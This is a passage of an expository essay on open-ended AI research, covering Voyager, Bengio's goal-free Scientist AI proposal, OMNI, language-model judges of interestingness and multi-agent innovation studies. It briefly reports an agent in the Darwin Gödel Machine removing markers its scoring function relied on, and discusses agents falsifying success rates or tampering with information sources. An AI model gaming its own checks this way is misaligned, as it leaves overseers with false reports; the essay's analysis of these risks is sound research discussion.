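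Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier agents its developers tested. The developers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Replacing the task proposals with a random sequence of tasks cut the number of items by 93 percent, and removing the judge cut it by 73 percent. Without the skill library, progress levelled off.

The 93 percent figure shows that the order of tasks matters, which is unsurprising in a game where an iron pickaxe requires a stone one first. It does not show that the agent has to choose the order. A closer test compared Voyager's own proposals with a sequence that people wrote in advance, and the written sequence also did worse. But a written sequence cannot respond to what happens in the game. The developers did not compare Voyager with a person who watched the game and chose each next task, so the advantage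 could come from adapting the tasks, regardless of who adapts them.

People also set Voyager's overall goal. Its prompt contained a standing instruction to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the best Minecraft player in the world, along with guidance that tasks should be new but not too hard. The developers described the result as a form of novelty search carried out through prompts. GPT-4 chose the individual tasks, such as crafting a pickaxe, but much of what it knew about Minecraft came from text that players had written.

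### The rule behind the goals

Every self-directed agent described so far also chooses its goals by a rule that people wrote, such as seeking novelty or maximising learning progress. If the agent could rewrite that rule, it would need another rule for deciding which rewrite was better. However many levels the designers add, the system did not choose the top one, unless it changes at random. This regress suggests that no system really sets its own goals.

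The objection is right about ultimate origins, but it applies equally to people. Chemists did not choose to be curious, and Colas and colleagues note that human skill-learning emerged from natural selection. Yet a chemist who drops one research problem for another has set a goal in any ordinary sense.

The claim that fixed rules prevent endless novelty has a problem: if every fixed rule did so, self-set goals would not help, because the system would still choose them by a fixed rule. Defenders of the claim therefore have to separate rules that name an outcome, such as reaching the end of a maze, from rules that do not, such as finding something new. Lehman and Stanley draw this distinction when they deny that novelty is an objective. The distinction is reasonable, but people can write rules of the second kind, and have done so since at least 2008. The argument therefore requires a rule that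 keeps generating goals, but the system need not be the source of that rule.

Whether the agent or something else applies the rule also matters less than it seems. Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, chooses at the start of each game how much weight to give the score and how much to give exploration. Its developers never mentioned goals, but Colas and colleagues observe that the same code becomes autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, if one counts the choosing mechanism as part of the agent. By the same reasoning, POET as a whole could count as setting its own goals, although none of its walkers does.

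"Self-directed" is still a useful term if it describes how much a system decides without a person. Voyager chooses its next task. IMAGINE's agent can form a goal that nobody listed in advance. Agents that learn their own progress functions also decide what counts as success. None of the artificial systems in the table is designed to revise its general selection rule, though one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents came close when it removed the markers that its scoring function relied on.

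Prioritizing goals by learning progress gives some protection against an agent setting itself tests it already passes, because a goal it always reaches gets no priority. This protection lasts only while the agent cannot edit the rule or falsify its own success rates, which is a reason to keep the top-level rule fixed.

Wang and colleagues' argument for POET, that people are slow to think of the next problem, is a better practical reason to hand over the choice of goals. But a separate module can generate the problems, and the system that solves them need not choose any.

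### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, goes further and proposes removing the goals as well, for safety reasons. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a Scientist AI that would suggest hypotheses and experiments. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to stating probabilities, and have no goals.

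The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data and gives each a weight, which rises with how well the theory fits and falls with its length. If two theories fit equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, it gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to these weights. Research would proceed in a cycle:

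1. The world model generates competing theories from the data so far.
2. An experiment generator proposes experiments, favouring those likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right.
3. A second copy of the system screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.
4. People carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

The measure in step 2 is expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about the theories minus the average uncertainty after the result. If theories A and B are equally likely, the current uncertainty is one bit.

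| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if A is true | Chance if B is true | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Weak test | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| Irrelevant test | 70% | 70% | 0 bits |

Nobody can work this out for every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate it from simulated cases. To make each case, they would draw an experiment, then a theory according to its weight, then a result that the theory predicts. They would use the estimates as the reward for training the experiment generator.

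### Whether choosing experiments already takes a goal

A critic could argue that the "reward" gives the system a goal. A generator trained to favour informative experiments prefers some outcomes to others, and Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as having such preferences. Colas and colleagues list information gain among the signals that other researchers use to make agents curious. The research cycle raises a further difficulty, because people add the results of the system's proposed experiments to its data. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would turn it into an agent.

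Their reply is that the preference would apply only to simulated results. The generator would train on these inside the computer, so it would never be rewarded for how a real experiment turned out. It would answer each query with no memory of earlier ones, and people would decide what to do with its proposals. Bengio and colleagues concede that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect. They also accept that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some agency.

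These measures would make the preference narrow and easy to inspect but would not remove it, since something still has to rank the decisive test above the irrelevant one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) concede more on this point in the later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They divide the system into a Predictor, which only estimates probabilities, and a surrounding program called the Scaffold. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Any agency the system needs, for example "for creative thought", goes into the Scaffold, whose code people can audit. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, similarly describes an idea generator whose output a neutral estimator checks.

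The 2026 design allows that creative work may need a part that chooses, but keeps it separate from the part that judges what is true. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which presents itself as complementary to the programme, Bengio's group asks that any selection outside the Predictor follow criteria written down in advance and open to audit. People would therefore supply the selection rule, as they do in AlphaEvolve and Voyager. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor, not agents that somebody might build around it.

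If Scientist AI worked as designed, it would be a strong counterexample to the claim that endless novelty requires self-set goals. One fixed rule, to reduce uncertainty about its theories, could produce a very long series of experiments, because surprising results lead to new theories, which need new tests. But Scientist AI is still a proposal. In 2025 its designers acknowledged that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a small network to write. The 2026 paper states what the step that separates facts from mere claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

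The designers compare the search for theories to someone with poor eyesight looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They acknowledge that giving the system all existing human theories would ensure that it doesn't miss any of them, but would not guarantee that it finds a better one, which matters most for innovation.

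## Who decides what is interesting

Scientist AI would favour experiments that reduce its uncertainty, but most such experiments aren't worth doing. Counting the grains of sand on a beach, for example, would reduce uncertainty about their number. Every open-ended process faces this problem, because new things are easy to make and most are worthless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that endlessly arranges silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and the robot can learn it, so a system that checks only for novelty and learning progress would never stop it.

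Something therefore has to judge which new things to pursue. On Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, visitors did this by clicking on images they liked. If the aim is to make things people care about, people are the obvious judges, but they are slow.

A formula can judge what is interesting much faster than a person can. Novelty search uses distance from earlier behaviours, and other systems use learning progress or a measure of complexity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and it is highest for random noise, since the shortest way to reproduce noise is usually to store all of it. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, conclude that formulas of this kind are either uncomputable or miss what people mean by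 complexity. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an algorithm that rewards novelty can produce endless solutions that are superficially different but all trivial.

Zhang and colleagues propose a third judge, a language model trained on human writing, which they call a model of interestingness. People often write about what they find fascinating or dull, so such a model has probably learned much about what interests them.

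### OMNI

OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting. Jenny Zhang, its first author, later led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

1. Test the agent on every task at intervals and keep two running averages of its success rate, one that responds quickly to change and one that responds slowly. The gap between them measures learning progress. Adjust it so that tasks the agent rarely completes count for more.
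2. Tell a language model what the game contains and which tasks the agent already does well. Ask which of the remaining tasks a person would find interesting to learn next.
3. Multiply the weight of every task the model considers boring by 0.001.
4. Pick training tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose one interesting task has a weight of 0.1, and nine near-copies of tasks the agent can already do have a weight of 0.3 each. With learning progress alone, the agent would practise the interesting task about 4 percent of the time. After step 3, it would practise it about 97 percent of the time.

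Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. Their second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 possible sequences of instructions. The third used a simulated kitchen with no list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done them.

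| Tasks learned (median of 10 runs) | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that can make one pickaxe needs little extra training to make two.

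The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The version with learning progress alone received randomly generated tasks, most of them too difficult, so OMNI may have done better because GPT-4's tasks were feasible, not because they were interesting. Zhang and colleagues also tested each method only on tasks that method had sampled.

OMNI tested the language model's judgement by replacing it with a perfect judge that followed the researchers' own definition of an interesting task. The system did almost as well with the language model as with the perfect judge. But in Crafter, a task counted as boring if it repeated an interesting one with a different number, and in two further tests, if it combined interesting tasks or reworded them. The experiments therefore show that a language model can recognise redundancy. They did not test whether it can tell which of two quite different research projects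 is more promising, which is much harder.

### OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the whole training environment, including the reward. It can vary anything its physics simulator can represent, while POET was limited to the obstacles its designers had listed.

1. Start an archive with three short task descriptions. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including failed ones.
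2. Show these to a language model and ask it to propose a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Have a language model write the environment as a program that sets up the world, updates it, pays the reward and decides when an attempt is over. If the code doesn't run, return the error messages to the model, up to five times.
4. Show a language model the new task next to the most similar ones in the archive, and ask whether it is interestingly different. Discard it if not.
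5. Train a simulated robot on the task, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task.
6. Run a separate function, also written by the language model, that checks whether the robot succeeded.
7. If it did, store the task as solved. Otherwise, have the model revise the environment and train again. After a set number of failures, store the task as failed and go back to step 1.

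Step 4 checks whether a task is interesting because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new.

In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross it. The robot failed to learn to push a box onto a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the box. Over the whole run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check in step 4 discarded only one proposed task. The proposals may have been good, or a language model may seldom reject tasks that a similar model has proposed.

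Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and with one that used learning progress only. For the second, they deleted the requests for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipped step 4. They report that the full system produced a significantly wider variety of tasks than either. But in this comparison they assumed the robot could learn every task instead of training it, and they ran each version only three times. With so few runs, an exact version of their statistical test cannot give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other.

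They did train robots in a second comparison, with five runs of each version. Enhanced POET had measured progress by counting new environments that were neither too easy nor too hard and that the system eventually solved. Faldor and colleagues added the condition that a language model must find the task interesting given the tasks already solved. The full system scored significantly higher than the other two versions, and its count kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to run it. The measure favours the full system, which is the only version that both has an archive and is prompted to produce the kind of task being counted.

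In the evaluation, fifty participants judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and they agreed with the automatic check 72.7 percent of the time. Nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting. The disagreement over success is also worrying, because the archive records what the robot can do and later proposals build on that record.

### Stories, poems and human readers

People often disagree about which of two stories is better, and no program can settle it by running a test. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adapts MAP-Elites to this kind of problem. It keeps stories in a grid, which might run from romance to horror in one direction and from happy to tragic endings in the other. The program puts a story from the grid into a prompt, and a language model writes another like it. A second language model answers simple questions, such as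 whether the text is a high-quality story about a spy and a politician. The probability it gives to "yes" is the quality score. Its answers about genre and ending determine the new story's cell, and the new story replaces the one already there if it scores higher.

This method clearly beat every alternative on the language model's own scores. Bradley and colleagues then had people read samples without knowing which method had produced them. The readers were co-authors of the paper and some of their colleagues.

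| Method | People's score for the whole set | Average quality rating by people | Agreement between people and model on the kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hand-picked examples in every prompt, no search | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Quality diversity through AI feedback | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |

The score in the first column is higher when a set has good texts of every kind. The new method only matched the simplest alternative on this score, even though that alternative did no searching, and readers rated the alternative's individual texts higher. The language model identified the kind of text reasonably well, agreeing with people about as often as two people agreed with each other. But the large improvement in the model's scores mostly disappeared when people did the scoring.

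The model's quality scores generally rose and fell with people's ratings, but the link weakened among texts that the model scored near the maximum, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that the model rated more highly than people did. This is a problem because MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so the longer the search runs, the more of its archive will come from the range where the scores are least reliable.

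A person also has to name the axes of the grid. When Bradley and colleagues asked for stories that ranged from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many of the results focused on one character and neglected how the two interacted. They suggest having a language model propose the axes as well.

In another experiment, GPT-4 both wrote poems and rated them. Evolving the poems gave a total score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written independently. Given what happened with the stories, GPT-4's ratings alone are weak evidence that readers would prefer the evolved poems.

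### Searching for artificial life

Kumar and colleagues, including Kenneth Stanley, used a vision-language model to judge simulated worlds. Their method, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), relies on CLIP, a model trained to turn images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture is close to a caption that describes it. A researcher can type "a caterpillar" and have a search program adjust the rules of a simulation until its final image is close to those words. In a world of moving particles, this worked only with at least 1,000 particles.

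ASAL can also search without a description. To score how long a world keeps producing new sights, the program takes images at intervals and finds the earlier image most similar to each one:

score = average, over the sampled images, of the similarity to the most similar earlier image

Low scores are better. A world that freezes immediately scores 1, because every image has an identical predecessor. If the similarities for three later images are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is their average, 0.7. Novelty search uses the same idea but describes behaviour differently. Lehman and Stanley chose which numbers to record about a robot, whereas here CLIP produces them from what it learned about pictures and captions.

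Kumar and colleagues applied this to a family of worlds in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. They scored all 262,144 possible sets of rules, and Conway's Game of Life, the most famous, came in the top 5 percent. That is encouraging but not very precise, since the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 sets of rules. Each simulation lasted 2,048 steps on a small grid, so the score covers a short stretch of time.

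ASAL had no human raters. Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with another vision model and then with a pixel comparison, and judged the resulting collections themselves. They thought CLIP was slightly better than the other model and that both were much better than pixels. This is a reason to prefer a trained model to raw pixels, but it doesn't establish that worlds with better scores hold people's interest for longer. Two worlds can also look quite different and both be dull.

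Later work gives people more control over the result. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) focuses on the version of ASAL in which a person describes the target.

### Whether models share people's taste

Few researchers have compared what exploring agents pursue with what people would choose. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) observes that such agents either define interestingness relative to their own history or take it from a foundation model, without checking it against people's actual choices. Its examples include OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and The AI Scientist, which uses a language model to judge its own research ideas.

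The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues offers some indirect evidence about AI taste. Its AI reviewers agreed with the human experts that neither paper deserved acceptance, but a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times. A test of taste would have to include some excellent ideas, preferably ones that looked unpromising at first.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it. If developers trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, it might learn to produce tasks that rate highly but that people would find pointless. OMNI is less vulnerable because nobody trained GPT-3 or GPT-4 on the ratings. In Bradley and colleagues' work, search alone caused similar problems, without any such training. They also found that judging text by its distance from a reference, which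 is roughly how ASAL judges images, was easier to exploit than asking a language model questions.

Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models as judges, in the hope that their blind spots differ. Kumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that foundation models are converging on similar representations of the world, and take this as a sign that the choice of model may not matter much. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the models may also share the same blind spots, and using several judges would add little protection.

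Such a judge may also favour familiar kinds of novelty, because a model trained on human writing has mostly seen praise for things that people already appreciate. Faldor and colleagues think that showing the model a growing archive of discoveries could take its judgement well beyond its training data, but they leave this for future research. Their longest run, at 200 rounds, was too short to show much about whether a model's standards drift or narrow as the archive grows.

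### The case for people

Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers, because the purpose of AI research is to produce things that are valuable to people. Their definition requires a system to be learnable for its observer, so a system whose products become too complex for people is no longer open-ended for them, even if it is still making discoveries. A superintelligence with a larger memory might remain open-ended to itself long after people could no longer follow it.

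Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building should help human observers keep up with it. They suggest automating explanations of what a system has learned and making teaching people part of its goal. A system could also contain a "proxy observer", a model that steers it towards things human observers would find new and learnable. OMNI's language model is an early example of a proxy observer.

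This argument supports making sure people can understand the results, but it doesn't show that people should choose what to pursue. A system could select every problem itself and still explain its answers well. People can also choose among things they don't understand, as a patron does when funding a mathematician.

A better reason to let people choose is that the results are supposed to serve them, and people can change their minds about what they want. The claim that people are good at recognising stepping stones is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues think people can sense potential without knowing where it leads. But Soros and Stanley left fitness out of their conditions for open-ended evolution because nobody knows beforehand which discoveries will lead to others. Both could be partly right, since people's sense of what is promising can beat chance and still miss most of what turns out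 to matter.

Hughes and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They add that a complete solution would also have to alert users to unexpected and possibly important results. That seems right, because people can't ask for a discovery they have never thought of. But it requires the system to judge which results are important before any human does.

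### The information barrier

ASAL's search for varied worlds generated 3.2 million candidates in each full run. Watching each one for ten seconds would take a person more than four years of full-time work. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are far fewer, but the material is much harder.

Tim Rocktäschel, one of Recursive's founders, describes this problem with an idea from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. According to The Decoder, Lem's "information barrier" is the point where knowledge grows so fast that people can no longer keep up or combine it meaningfully. Recursive wants to break through the barrier by fully automating the scientific method.

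Automated science could help with part of this, since a system that reads everything could connect results from fields whose specialists never meet. But it would also add to what people have to read, so the barrier would remain for them even if machines got past it. Under the definition in the 2024 paper, which Rocktäschel also co-wrote, a system that people can no longer follow is no longer open-ended for them. The two positions are compatible only if the system also makes its discoveries easier to understand. According to the paper, human technology stays open-ended for people because they compress knowledge into forms that society can remember. Shorter proofs and good textbooks would help human observers more than additional theorems would.

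### Choosing from a shortlist

As a compromise, the machine can produce and filter candidates, and people can choose from what is left. Woolley and Stanley sped up maze solving with a simple form of this, pairing a person with novelty search. But mazes are an easy case, because anyone can recognise progress by looking at a map.

Bradley and colleagues similarly imagined a writer browsing a varied collection of their stories for inspiration. Their readers' scores measured the quality of the collections, but not whether writers who used them wrote better stories. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) divides the work differently for three-dimensional art. A multimodal model repeatedly chooses between pairs of evolved forms and writes down its reasoning, which the artist can inspect for every generation. This keeps the artist in charge of the project without requiring thousands of clicks.

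Zhang and colleagues propose feeding people's judgements back into the model, so that it learns from its errors. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, by analogy with the method developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. This would let a limited number of human judgements cover many more candidates, but the search would still be optimising against a model that people would have to keep correcting.

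Any shortlist risks leaving out good ideas. Suppose a system produces 10,000 research ideas, of which 100 are good, and a model shortlists 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the rest. People then read 1,070 ideas instead of 10,000, and about one in 13 is good instead of one in 100. But the model has rejected 20 good ideas. If it rejected them because they resembled nothing that people had praised before, they may include the most original ones. People could look for them in a random sample of the rejects, but they would have to read about 450 ideas to find each good one.

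## Innovation by populations and institutions

A model that shortlists research ideas judges them all by the same preferences, so an idea it wrongly rejects is probably lost. In human science, a proposal that one funder turns down may appeal to another, and a stubborn scientist may pursue it anyway. Some researchers therefore attribute endless invention to collectives rather than individuals. No organism aims at the products of evolution, and nobody directs science as a whole. MAP-Elites and the Darwin Gödel Machine use a little of this idea by keeping an archived population of candidates inside one algorithm.

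If novelty comes from groups rather than individuals, no single AI would need to choose its own goals. Each agent could have a limited task, such as checking one proof or testing one material, while the group as a whole kept inventing. This would appeal to people who worry about AI systems with their own goals, provided the group does keep inventing and limits on its members also limit the group.

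Evolution is a better precedent than science, because scientists choose many of their own problems. Ecoffet and colleagues compare evolution's incentive to survive and reproduce with the rules of an economy, which influence what people make without specifying any product.

### Learners that change one another's problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues developed the theory for AI in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). Hughes later co-led the 2024 paper on superintelligence. The 2019 paper uses the term "problem problem" for people's slowness in devising new challenges, the difficulty that POET was built to remove. This slowness matters because an agent can become only as clever as its environment requires.

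Their example is a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19×19 board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the best solution is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones makes it ordinary Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other. Suppose a predator learns to ambush deer at a waterhole by day. Deer that drink at night survive more often, so the ambush stops working and the predator has to learn to hunt in the dark, which makes the night dangerous too. Each animal does whatever currently works best, without looking for novelty, and new behaviour appears because what works keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". In POET, a program generates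 the obstacle courses, whereas in an autocurriculum the other learners create the challenges.

Cooperation creates problems too. If several herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another animal, and together they ruin the grass. No herder can prevent this alone, but the group can make a rule against overgrazing and punish those who break it. Leibo and colleagues treat such institutions as inventions of the group. The rule creates a further problem, because somebody has to enforce it and each herder would rather leave that to the others.

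These processes can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock prompts the opponent to learn to beat paper, and so on back to the start. The players keep adapting without producing anything new. Developers of game-playing programs reduce this problem by training against a large, varied set of earlier versions as well as the latest one.

### Cumulative culture

Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such circles because of an exceptionally long cultural memory. Competition for resources prompts innovations, people copy the useful ones, and the population grows, which increases competition again. A large population is also less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies. This loop could continue until the population reaches an environmental limit that no innovation can overcome. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether autocurricula would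 give artificial agents enough variety.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether learning agents can accumulate skills across generations. In one task, the agent guesses the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it has to visit goals on a small grid in the right order and can see only the nine squares in front of it. One version of their method works like this:

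1. Train a population of agents from scratch and pick the one that performs best at the end.
2. Put that agent in the environments of a new population, which also starts from scratch and can watch it.
3. Reduce the chance of seeing it from 100 percent at the beginning of training to zero at the end, so that the learners have to manage alone.
4. Pick the best of the new population and go back to step 2.

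The learners were rewarded only for their own scores, not for imitation. On the digit task, agents that followed one earlier generation outscored an agent that trained continuously for as long as five generations. On the grid, accumulation also beat a continuous run of the same total length. Cook and colleagues conclude that agents with a single long lifetime settle too early on what they learned first. Resetting part of the neural network also helped with this, and combining resets with generations worked best.

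The researchers also tested a faster kind of accumulation, in which agents adapt without changing their weights. These agents first had to learn how to learn from others by training beside a demonstrator that could see information hidden from them. When the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied too heavily on copying and later accumulated less. When it was too erratic, they never learned to copy.

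These results show that a succession of agents with fixed rewards can outdo one long-lived agent. They do not show endless novelty, because each task had a best possible score. A program also picked the demonstrators by their scores, so the agents did not choose whom to copy.

### Two research societies

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists pursue whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and restricts what they share. Ecoffet and colleagues expect central control to greatly impair progress. But the free society might also publish discoveries that should perhaps stay secret, such as more effective biological weapons. They offer the comparison as a metaphor, not as evidence, and conclude that nobody knows exactly how to get the most benefit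 from a system of innovation at the least risk.

The comparison combines two separate questions, who chooses the problems and who controls the flow of information. A society could let scientists choose their problems and still manage what they share. This might not reduce invention much, since experiments on groups suggest that unlimited sharing is not always best for discovery.

### Who tells whom

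Little Alchemy 2 is a video game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water. It has 720 items. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Risi and colleagues gave a text version to groups of six GPT-3.5 agents. Each group started with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 turns. In fully connected groups, every agent could see what all the others had tried. Other groups were split into three pairs, and an agent occasionally visited another pair for 50 turns.

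Nisioti and colleagues expected the pairs to do better because some discoveries need items from separate chains of combinations. Wool, for example, needs both scissors and a sheep, which lie at the ends of different chains. If all the players see the first success, they all follow the same chain. Separate pairs can follow different chains, and a visitor then brings the results together.

The pairs beat the fully connected groups only when copying was automatic, meaning that any item an agent made appeared at once in its neighbours' inventories. Without automatic copying, GPT-3.5 agents were slow to use each other's discoveries, and the choice of network made no difference. A single GPT-3.5 agent found no more items than an agent that combined items at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the theory about networks than for the claim that language models can form an inventive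 group, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) went beyond fixed networks in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, using a language model to evolve programs that decide, after every turn, which agent learns of which past attempts. Each program can read every agent's inventory and memory, but it cannot change them or tell an agent what to try next. An agent receives at most 20 records a turn and can use the items in them only on its next attempt. To keep an item, the agent has to make it itself.

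The search used ten simulated agents as players, following a rule that predicts human choices in the game well. The score was the number of different items the group found in 150 turns. Colas and colleagues ran the search five times, took the best program from each run, and compared these with simpler sharing schemes, including pairs with visits.

| Test | Average gain over the simpler schemes |
|---|---|
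| Ten simulated players, as in the search | 33% |
| Twenty simulated players | 49% |
| Six simulated players | 17% |
| Language-model players | 16% |
| A reduced game with 86 reachable items | 12% |

The best single program gained 37 percent. Several of the evolved rules are easy to understand. Some share only items that few agents own, and one sends failed combinations to agents that hold both ingredients so that they don't waste a turn trying them. Others split the agents into specialised groups and mix the groups later.

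Colas and colleagues then replayed the best programs' schedules with the same senders, receivers and timing, but chose the shared records at random. The average score fell from 88 items to 67, about what agents achieved without sharing. In this game, the content of the messages mattered, and the shape of the network alone had no effect. Nisioti and colleagues did find that the network had an effect, but in their work copied items were permanent, which strengthens the effect of following the crowd.

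These programs control the flow of information centrally but let each player decide what to try, so they match neither of the two imaginary societies. This arrangement can evidently beat both isolation and indiscriminate sharing, at least in a game with fixed rules and a finite list of items. It also requires a coordinator who knows everything that every member knows, and no research ministry has that knowledge. Colas and colleagues acknowledge this requirement, and they have not yet tested the programs with human groups.

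### Large communities of agents

In *TerraLingua*, language-model agents live on a grid where they must find food, and they die when their energy or allotted time runs out. They can reproduce, steal energy from each other and leave written notes that outlast them. Later agents can read, edit or destroy these notes, so the notes serve as the community's memory.

In one run, early notes about first encounters led to proposals for cooperation, which later agents developed into a formal protocol for sharing energy. In another example, some agents issued notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", others answered with manifestos for freedom, and more orders followed. It is hard to tell how much of this political behavior the agents invented and how much they recalled, because the models were trained on a great deal of writing about human politics. A language model also did most of the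 interpreting, including working out which notes descended from which.

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. People configure the agents, supply them with material and can steer them. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents from January to June 2026 and analysed the 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distances between texts. Identical texts have a distance of zero, and unrelated posts by two different people on Reddit have a distance of about 0.89.

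| Average distance | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Between one author's own posts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| From the most similar posts by other authors | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The agents were far less varied than people on both measures. Part of the gap may come from length, topic and language models' stock phrases, which all affect the distances.

Variety also fell over time. The distance between an agent's own posts shrank by about 0.013 a week, or nearly 3 percent of its level, over the agent's first four weeks. The agents' drift towards one another was much weaker, and no longer clearly different from zero when Lai and colleagues compared older and newer agents in the same week. Of the agents they could follow for at least four weeks, 65 percent became more repetitive, but only 45 percent became more like the others. Lai and colleagues call the trend "semantic collapse",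 which is a strong name for it. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) also studied Moltbook and found that where a community's language converged, it was mostly because the agents posting there had changed. Agents that stayed for a long time did not generally adapt to the group.

About 13 percent of the regular agents ranked in the top fifth on both measures of variety. To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Among owners of agents with more varied output, 69 percent judged their agent by its originality, compared with 39 percent of the other owners. Both groups changed their agents' settings about equally often, but owners of varied agents were more likely to have changed the model, tools or sources of information. One man described feeding his agent books.

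These are correlations in a small sample of volunteers, but they bear on the proposal to give each agent a limited task. The owner with the library card avoided narrow tasks because he thought an agent would end up interested in nothing else. But another owner's agent had a structured job in investment analysis and was still among the most varied on the site by the first measure. So a limited task need not make an agent repetitive if somebody keeps supplying fresh material and asking for points they haven't thought of, as people did on Moltbook.

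### AI help and collective variety

The same narrowing can affect people who use AI. Studies reviewed by Lai and colleagues include experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced better individual work but less varied work overall. If ten writers each accept a model's best suggestion for an opening, each may end up with a better one than they would have written alone, but the ten openings may be similar. In a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues, 94 percent of the toy designs people made with AI help overlapped in concept, compared with none of those made without it.

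Using several models may not help much. Lai and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that the outputs of different language models resemble each other far more than the work of different people does.

Evidence about science supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Lai and colleagues cite work suggesting that heavy reliance on AI may concentrate research on the questions and methods that suit computers. This would fit Cao and Yang's observation that AI discovery advances fastest where results are easy to check. Each scientist who moved to such a question could be making a sensible choice, but science as a whole would explore a narrower range of questions.

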